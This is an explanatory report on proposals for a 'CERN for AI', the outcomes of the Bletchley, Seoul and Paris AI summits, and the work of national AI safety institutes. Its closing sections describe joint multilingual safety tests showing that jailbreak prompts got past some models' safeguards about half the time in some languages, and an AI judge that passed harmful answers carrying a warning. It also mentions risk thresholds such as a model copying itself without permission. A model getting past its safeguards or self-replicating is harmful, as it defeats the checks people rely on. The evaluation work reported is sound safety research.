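# Pooled international AI research at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits: what was proposed and what was built

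## The proposals for an international AI laboratory

In pooled international AI research, several countries share money, staff, equipment or results under common rules. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics organisation in Geneva. Politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies proposed versions of it between 2023 and 2025. During the same period, governments held three international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The summits did not produce such a laboratory. Governments instead set up lighter arrangements, including national institutes that test AI models and a shared scientific report.

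The question before the summits was whether countries should do advanced AI research together and, if so, what they should share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for international action. Many of the societies that could gain most from AI lack the money, equipment and training to build or use it. And a country's own rules may not protect its people from a dangerous system that a foreign firm develops. Neither reason directly implies a need for a laboratory, and the people who called for one had quite different institutions in mind.

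### How CERN works

CERN was established by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, which opened for signature in Paris in July 1953 and entered into force in September 1954. Only states can be members. Each sends up to two delegates to a Council, which sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and new programmes need a two-thirds majority, and a decision to admit a new member must be unanimous. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

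A state's contribution to CERN depends on its national income. On CERN's published scale for 2026, 25 member states pay 1.232 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. Ten associate members bring the total to about 1.28 billion francs, which is most of CERN's yearly budget. Since 2010, CERN has accepted applications from states anywhere in the world. New members also pay towards the machines that earlier members bought.

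The money goes into particle accelerators, which the members' scientists share. CERN does no work for military purposes and must publish its results or make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. The convention also allows a member to withhold information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security. This exception matters little in particle physics, but it could cover most of what a shared AI laboratory would want to study, because governments and companies guard their best models closely.

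CERN also works slowly. In May 2026 its Council asked management to prepare a decision on the next large accelerator, and it hopes to make that decision by 2028, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026), a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, moves faster, and its costs rise faster too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might steer AI by controlling computing power ("compute"), estimates that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least $100 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that buying the machines typically costs about ten times as much as the run. A computing centre for one such run would therefore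 have cost around a billion dollars, roughly the scale of CERN's yearly income. But the 2025 paper treats runs of 10^29 operations, a thousand times larger, as possible by 2030. Even with cheaper chips, contributions that grow with national income would hardly be enough to keep a laboratory at the frontier.

### Three projects under one name

The main argument for modelling an international AI laboratory on earlier scientific collaborations is the high fixed cost of the equipment. Countries built CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER together because the equipment was too expensive for universities and for some states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to a large computing cluster, and possibly to the factories that make its chips. In the simplest version, the shared cluster would serve any large AI research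 project. The paper also distinguishes three more specific missions: training frontier models, building AI for public benefit (for example, in clean energy or medical research), and learning to understand and control how AI systems behave.

These missions need different members and different rules about results. The table combines the options in that paper with the more detailed designs of Ho and colleagues.

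| Mission | What members pool | Who may join | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Money for a very large computing cluster, perhaps for chip factories | Ideally states from every region, rivals included | Users in member countries, through a controlled online service or licensed national bodies |
| AI for public benefit | Money from states and development programmes, technology from companies | States, with companies, charities and local businesses as partners | Countries and groups that the market serves badly, at fair prices |
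| AI safety research | Compute, engineers, researchers and access to companies' models | A few governments, companies and civil society groups at first, many more later | Everyone, for safety findings; members first, for inventions with commercial value |

CERN's rule of open publication suits the safety mission fairly well but suits the frontier mission badly, because publishing a frontier model means releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. The 2024 paper therefore considers keeping the weights in the laboratory and selling access, or sending them to licensed organisations in each member country, which would require very strong information security at each one. The laboratory would release the weights freely only when the risk seemed low enough, perhaps once better models had overtaken the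 old one.

Unlike the other two, a frontier laboratory might calm a race between rival states. In the paper, each country raises its investment a little at a time, watches whether the others do the same, and holds back the next instalment if it has doubts about safety. The more a country puts into the common project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. ITER is a precedent for cooperation between rivals, since the United States, China and Russia all pay for it.

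The same paper warns that such a laboratory could be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could capture it and hold a monopoly. There is no widely accepted plan for governing it. CERN's rule of one state, one vote offers little help, because it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a vote equal to Estonia's over the most powerful AI system in the world.

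### Two designs with companies inside

Ho and colleagues published their designs in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and both of the laboratories they proposed would need cooperation from AI companies like those two.

The first was a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and industry that would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it. It was modelled on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and on the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Instead of training its own models from scratch, the Collaborative could buy access from leading developers, or pay them to build systems for languages and needs that the market neglects. More speculatively, access to its technology could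 reward states that agree to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI, and its systems could repair security holes in critical infrastructure or help to monitor compliance with AI rules.

The paper's main concern about this design was the spread of dangerous technology. A model good enough to defend infrastructure against hostile AI is likely to be a highly capable general-purpose system, and so very dangerous in the wrong hands. The Collaborative would have to give a broad coalition such systems or access to them. The paper suggested excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that accept common rules, but either step would narrow the membership that was supposed to make the body legitimate. It also expressed doubt that access would help poor countries much without schooling, infrastructure and local firms able to use the technology, and left open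 whether the money would do more good in other development work.

The second design, the AI Safety Project, is closer to CERN. It would bring leading researchers together to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, and give them large amounts of compute and engineering support. The economic argument for a common fund is that safety knowledge benefits everyone, so without one, each company and country has reason to leave the expense to others.

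Ho and colleagues saw two obstacles. The first was that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they can study those models closely and influence how their employers build them. Joint appointments would reduce this loss. The second was that companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse access to their models, since visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, imitate the model from its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues noted, however, that the access needed depends on the research. Designing tests for dangerous capabilities requires only sending a model questions and reading its replies. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, requires the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

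The Safety Project would also differ from CERN in its access to what it studies. CERN owns its accelerators, whereas the Safety Project would own computers but have to borrow the models from private firms, which could refuse its terms. The authors concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether such a project would be the most effective way to make AI safer. Their division of research by the access it needs suggests a cheaper alternative, since government testers can do the first kind of work without a joint laboratory.

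### A single laboratory and a ban on the rest

Three months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a much more drastic plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches or outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of compute.

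The ban would start with cloud-computing companies, which rent out most of the machines that AI developers use and already track how much each customer uses. Governments would order them to stop any training run above the limit. Later, the members would keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, which was low even in 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about twenty times as much, so the ban would have covered new models of a kind that the public was already using.

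The laboratory would begin with systems at about GPT-4's level. Researchers would look for designs with comparable abilities whose behaviour they could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If the proofs failed, they would stop building. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its scientists would face prison for leaks. It might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only a small group would see the most sensitive research.

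MAGIC, the international laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would reverse most of CERN's rules. It would keep its research secret, whereas CERN publishes. It would also be exclusive by law, while CERN's machines are unique because of their cost and another country could legally build a larger one. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent. But industry had safer chemicals to switch to, and they conceded that they lacked substantial evidence for safer designs of AI. They also conceded that one central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, and that compute would become a poorer measure of danger as developers learned to achieve more with less of it.

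The two proposals rest on different views of whether research can make AI safer while a race continues. Ho and colleagues assumed that it can, so their laboratories would add to companies' work without restricting it. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, argued that competition favours unsafe systems because safer ones cost more and are less capable. If they are right, companies would have little incentive to use a shared safety laboratory's findings without a ban. *Taking control* (2023), which sets MAGIC within a wider package of policies, states explicitly that the consortium would depend on a global cap on compute to do its research without being drawn into the race. Hausenloy and colleagues left aside whether the ban was politically feasible, although it is the most demanding part of their plan.

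### What a summit could deliver

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed three international bodies in an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Governments should begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the evidence and report on it to governments. An international "CERN for AI safety" would follow, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the IAEA. All three had counterparts in the July paper by Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for him. Hassabis added the order, which puts the cheapest and least intrusive body first and delays the laboratory until governments agree on what they need to study.

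His later remarks show that the later steps had become much less likely. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported that, at the time of the Paris summit, he still thought rules for AI had to be international but said this "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". By July 2026 he was asking the United States to set up a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by government, to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This proposal is closer to the inspectorate he had placed last in 2023, but it would put one government in charge.

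A summit is better suited to his first step than to his second. Leaders who meet for a day or two can agree on a non-binding joint text, commission a report, and announce what each government will do and fund at home. They cannot create an organisation like CERN that quickly. European governments first signed an agreement in February 1952 that set up a council to plan the laboratory. They had to extend that agreement in June 1953, and opened the convention founding CERN for signature the next day. They then waited for ratifications until September 1954, more than two and a half years after the first agreement. By then they had settled the site, the first two accelerators, the voting rules and each state's share of the early costs.

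Negotiators for an AI laboratory would face all of that, and questions the physicists never had to settle: who may see a model's weights, what companies must hand over, and whether members may keep training competing models at home. A summit declaration could open such negotiations, much as the 1952 agreement did, but the treaty and the money from national budgets would have to come afterwards.

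## What happened to the laboratory idea at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, took up the idea of an international laboratory before the first summit had a date. In early June 2023 he was going to Washington with a three-part plan, according to Diana Villiers Negroponte in the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. Britain would host an AI summit that autumn, and Sunak would propose a global watchdog similar to the IAEA. He also wanted an international body to do AI research under the auspices of CERN itself. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had promoted the watchdog idea and met Sunak the week before, according to *Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog*.

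In Washington, the British government announced the summit. The summit would consider the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them together, according to the Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). By October, Britain's research proposal was much smaller. Fortune (2023) described draft summit papers in which Britain suggested that academics from different countries write a yearly "state of the science" report on AI safety. They would summarise existing research rather than produce their own.

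### Bletchley, November 2023

At Bletchley, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Its main promise about research was to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which would include existing and new collaborations between two or more countries. The governments gave the network no budget, staff or equipment, and named nobody to run it. They also agreed to develop scientific research in the public sector, but as part of each country's own policies. A joint laboratory could have counted as one of the new collaborations, but the declaration does not mention one.

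On the first day, international research collaborations were on the agenda of the seventh roundtable, chaired by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) list the roundtable's priorities for the next year: a shared understanding of frontier AI, a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluations, and partnerships to spread the benefits. Countries can coordinate research while each pays for its own. Participants at another table thought governments might share resources to build up their expertise. Scientists at the eighth roundtable wanted a great deal of research on new kinds of model that would be safe by design. Hausenloy and colleagues had planned similar research for MAGIC, their single world laboratory, but the scientists proposed only to gather a list of open questions. The UK government's *Roundtable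 Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023) do not mention a joint laboratory or research programme.

Some participants considered access to data and computing power among the most important conditions for AI safety, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But the only joint spending for which the summary gives a figure was £80 million to support responsible AI in Africa, announced by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

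Apart from the declaration, these documents are short summaries that the British hosts published. They do not mention a laboratory, but participants may have discussed one in a conversation that the chairs left out, or nobody may have raised it, so the omission does not show that governments considered the idea and turned it down. Britain's own contributions were a national AI Safety Institute and the scientific report, which it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to chair.

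The chair's summary also lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants wanted to return to at the next summits. The list does not include a laboratory. Most of the eight were about controlling AI companies and their products, for example whether companies should have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the main declaration at Seoul, but China did not. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the signatories supported one another's efforts to create or expand national safety institutes and research programmes, and promised to encourage cooperation by "nurturing networks between these organizations". The network vaguely described at Bletchley now had identifiable members, but each would remain a national body. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent,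 covered cooperation between these bodies.

The next day, again without China, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised a need for more cooperation in "joint research and talent development". This is the closest either text comes to pooled research. It appears under inclusivity, and its stated aim is to help countries, including developing ones, design and use AI. The ministers attached no money or institution to it.

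The ministers were more definite about risk. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without suitable safeguards. For example, a model could help terrorists or other non-state groups make biological weapons, or could copy itself without human permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

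### Paris, February 2025

France deliberately renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It includes neither a proposal for a joint laboratory nor the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

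The Paris summit statement does include a form of pooling. Founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support public and private projects and reduce fragmentation among them. The projects could involve data, model development, computing power, training or finance. Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, also began at the summit. The aims of these initiatives resemble the public-benefit mission among the earlier proposals for a CERN for AI, but they support scattered projects, and the statement does not provide for a common research staff or a shared machine.

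China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The American government gave no reasons at the time. Britain's objections did not concern pooled research, so its refusal is poor evidence of its view on a laboratory, but it does show how hard it had become to agree on even a non-binding text. Demis Hassabis, who had made a "CERN for AI safety" the second step of his three-step plan in 2023, told Axios that week, "There seems to be less cooperation," and compared AI with climate policy.

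The remaining eight policies from Bletchley fared little better than the laboratory. The table compares them with the Seoul declaration and ministerial statement and with the Paris statement.

| Raised at Bletchley | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Turn voluntary commitments into law and set common safety standards | Governments accept a role in setting rules for risk; leaders note new company commitments | Notes the voluntary commitments |
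| Presume models dangerous until proven safe | No such presumption; plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Nothing |
| Let governments test models early in training | Support for external evaluations, with no stage specified | Nothing |
| Limit how often a system may fail or surprise its users | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test models in use, with off-switches in critical infrastructure | Circumstances of use may count in assessing risk; no mention of off-switches | Nothing |
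| Settle the debate over open-source models | No position | Favours open models |
| Reduce interference in elections | Nothing specific | General promise to address risks to information |
| Share the benefits fairly | A full section on inclusivity | A main theme |

The Seoul summit took up parts of the safety agenda in weaker form, and the Paris summit dropped most of them. Fair access, the last item on the Bletchley list, became more prominent at both.

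### A European "CERN for AI"

On the last day of the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, which she described as "akin to a CERN for AI". According to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and InvestAI would add €50 billion. *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025) describes the part of the plan that concerns shared equipment, a new €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training AI models. Each would have about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as the centres that the EU was already setting up.

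The gigafactories resemble CERN in their equipment, since few European universities or young companies could buy 100,000 advanced chips. The fund comes to €5 billion per site, around four times what CERN receives from its members in a year. Von der Leyen also hoped that researchers from different countries would work together at the gigafactories, and said talent from all over the world was welcome.

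The two differ in most other respects. CERN's member states pay according to national income, while InvestAI would sell shares with different levels of risk and return. The EU budget would bear some of the risk to attract other investors. CERN's Council approves research programmes for the whole organisation, whereas the Commission promised computing power to scientists and to every company, large or small, so they could build their own models. The Commission spoke of "open innovation" but did not announce a duty to publish results, as CERN has. Von der Leyen presented the plan as Europe's answer to a global race that many people thought the United States and China were already leading.

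A gigafactory is therefore closest to the simplest version of the proposals, a large computing cluster for many separate users. The Commission also promised a European AI Research Council in which Europe could "pool resources". That sounds more like joint research, but the announcement included no budget for the council.

### Why no laboratory followed

Rivalry between the United States and China is a strong explanation for why no worldwide laboratory was built. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, conceded that some countries, including those two, hardly trust each other at all. He added that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the shared project while its own caught up. But rivalry with China cannot explain why the leaders who signed the Seoul declaration, all of them American allies or partners, announced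 no laboratory among themselves.

Secrecy may explain more of that. At Bletchley, AI companies agreed to support outside tests of their next models, which governments could arrange without a laboratory. Ho and colleagues had noted that some safety research needs deeper access to models, but a laboratory would not by itself have given governments that access.

Cost mattered too, though it was hardly decisive in Europe. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the most detailed budget. It puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. This is roughly eight times CERN's income over the same period, and the laboratory would soon have to replace many of its AI chips, which last only about four years. Microsoft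 alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Still, the Commission set out to raise several times the laboratory's budget for InvestAI. Most of that money would come from private investors, who can expect a return from rented computing power more easily than from published safety research.

Brundage thought the biggest obstacle was "the lack of a detailed plan", above all one that showed why companies and governments would want to take part. He sketched four steps. A small but growing group of countries and companies would first develop highly secure chips and data centres. Next they would do safety research together and agree on how to build more capable systems safely. Only then would they combine their computing power and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread its benefits around the world. The order matters because a joint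 project without good security would give thieves a single, very valuable target.

Brundage was unsure what to do about military AI, and left the commercial use of the results for others to work out. He worried that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy or concentrate power in a harmful way. To prevent the latter, he suggested giving governments and the public a say over the AI's behaviour and acceptable risks, and having randomly chosen people make some decisions.

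The Centre for Future Generations published a much more detailed proposal, and Brundage was among those who commented on it. Its laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, build large models from the most promising methods, and develop applications and hardware. Programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies, as ARPA, the American defence research agency, did, while in-house staff would handle the most sensitive work. Member countries would keep final control, with advice from two independent boards of experts. The founders would be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join at a lower level, without votes or access to the most sensitive models.

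Petropoulos and colleagues rejected an intergovernmental organisation like CERN because agreeing a treaty would take too long. They recommended a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership under EU law. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, has this form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it had trouble finding specialists, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. A laboratory could have the same trouble, because it would compete with AI companies for researchers.

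A detailed plan did exist by the Paris summit, but Petropoulos and colleagues had published it only about two weeks earlier, too late to shape InvestAI much. It was a plan for Europe and a few partners and had no solution to the rivalry between the United States and China, so Brundage's explanation still holds for a worldwide laboratory. It is weaker for a European one, since the Commission adopted the name and put its money into computing centres. Petropoulos and colleagues had criticised the EU's existing, smaller centres for lacking scale, a focused research strategy and rules suited to increasingly powerful AI, and of these the gigafactories addressed scale.

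Disagreement over purpose probably held back the laboratory more than the lack of a plan did, because nobody can settle a laboratory's members, budget or publication rules before deciding what it is for. The summits' emphasis moved from safety to adoption in the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris, about half the time CERN's founders needed for their treaty.

### New proposals after Paris

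The summit series continued in New Delhi in February 2026, but by then supporters of joint AI development were making their case outside the summits. In November 2025 Bengio and others published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which called on "mid-sized economies" to cooperate on frontier models. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), countries without their own models, or the hardware to train them, would otherwise have to choose between "dependence and weakness". The concern at Bletchley had been that frontier AI might be dangerous, and the *Blueprint* added the concern that other countries might control it.

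Altman was still publicly asking governments for common oversight. When the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met at Evian in June 2026, he asked them for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis, SecurityWeek reported.

By September 2026 the EU had expanded its computing plan to more sites, inviting bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public funding and at least €20 billion expected from other sources. These figures come from *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog that proposed a more specific use for public computing power.

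After OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos wrote that he feared a scientific world in which people chosen by AI companies have tools that nobody else can buy. Scientists also had reason to worry that a company's systems might absorb their unpublished ideas, and that companies would value quick results over human understanding. He proposed publicly funded frontier AI for researchers, with free basic access for all and an application process for projects that need more. He suggested that the EU and Canada build it together, since their political ties were growing closer and both were already investing in public computing, to which Canada had committed C$2 billion over five years.

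This plan is closer to CERN than the gigafactories are, in that it is meant to give scientists a shared instrument. But the scientists would use AI to study other subjects, and AI safety is not the main aim. The plan also depends on the public system being close to the frontier. If private models stay far ahead, researchers would still gain a more confidential place to work, but the inequality Koukoulopoulos described would remain.

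Macron returned to the subject of AI safety in November 2026, when he hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI companies and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which resulted from the meeting, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, share warnings of serious incidents, and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and methods. A repository lets researchers reuse one another's work, but the Call does not set up a joint laboratory or a common research fund.

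Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

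The Call revived one idea from Bletchley, the off-switch. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. But they accepted independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak. The agreement still set no common limits on risk, almost two years after ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them.

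## National AI safety institutes and their network

The summits left AI safety research largely to individual governments, and national AI safety institutes like the one Britain launched at Bletchley did much of the practical work.

### The British institute

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its core funding comes from the British budget. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had come from leading AI companies.

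The companies also supply the models. The institute tests the most powerful ones before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But because it is a research organisation and not a regulator, it cannot require a company to hand over a model, to allow more time for tests or to delay a release because of the results.

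The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, studies whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and how they influence people. Some of this work needs no company's permission. In 2026 the institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments therefore have less time to prepare after a company first offers a new ability under its own safeguards and before anyone can download a similar one.

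The institute publishes findings like these but withholds details that could help an attacker. Developers and British officials can therefore see more than the public can, and other governments see what Britain chooses to share.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Those calls had become louder after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The institute needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models, even though its advice matters most when they don't welcome it.

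### The American institute and two new names

The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, and later that year it and the British institute jointly tested one model from each company.

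Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It continued to test frontier models.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST also wrote that CAISI works with other institutes to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

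### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Cooperation on testing began in a smaller meeting on the second day at Bletchley. The participants were the European Union and the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had agreed to the main declaration but did not take part in this meeting.

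In the resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test the frontier models developed in their own countries. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where companies would offer the models. This arrangement gives the United States, home to most of the companies present, far more responsibility than any other country, and leaves most of the other governments dependent on the results it shares. The governments also planned to exchange staff, arrange research collaborations and work towards common testing methods.

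The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024, committing to cooperate more closely on the science of AI safety. Their institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The network's ten founding members were Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy, which did not join separately from the EU.

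The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members planned to share research results and build common testing practices, but each of the four plans includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could withhold any result and still keep to the statement.

### Three joint testing exercises

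In a joint testing exercise, several institutes test the same model and compare their methods and results. Network members published three such exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, in the multilingual test | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests; other members gave advice |
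| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for harmful requests; Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Five kinds of harmful request; cybersecurity tasks | 10, for harmful requests | For harmful requests: Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two more for cybersecurity | Tasks for AI agents | 9, for leaks and fraud | All members except the United States |

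The first exercise, a pilot, shows most clearly why it is hard to compare tests across countries. The British, American and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Each first gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore recorded 89.9% of the answers as correct, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

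The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different output length limits and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. Either difference can make a correct answer count as wrong, for instance if the limit cuts the model off before it finishes. After the teams corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, more than either institute's reported margin of error. The British team used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

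Debugging could not resolve the differences between the teams' results on the second test, SQuAD2.0, in which a model answers questions about a text and has to recognise when the text contains no answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team had it reason before answering and spent time refining more detailed instructions. The American team's score was 82.7, Singapore's was 77.5 and Britain's was 73.3, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing parts of an answer.

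No team had made a mistake. A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get its best performance, so two countries could test the same model competently and still disagree about whether it had crossed a danger threshold of the kind that ministers discussed in Seoul. To avoid this, they would have to agree on how much effort testers should make as well as on which questions to use.

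Only the American institute ran the third test, and it used worked examples in English for all fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and they tried this in the second exercise.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of language models by national institutes in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or breaches of privacy. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated one language each. A third AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes then checked its judgments.

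On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded safely to only about half of them.

The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. A country without speakers of a language therefore cannot safely rely on an AI judge alone to grade tests in that language.

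A common test may need different correct answers in different countries, even if it is translated perfectly. Canada's institute found this problem with a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, one of those testing whether a model would help violate copyright. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

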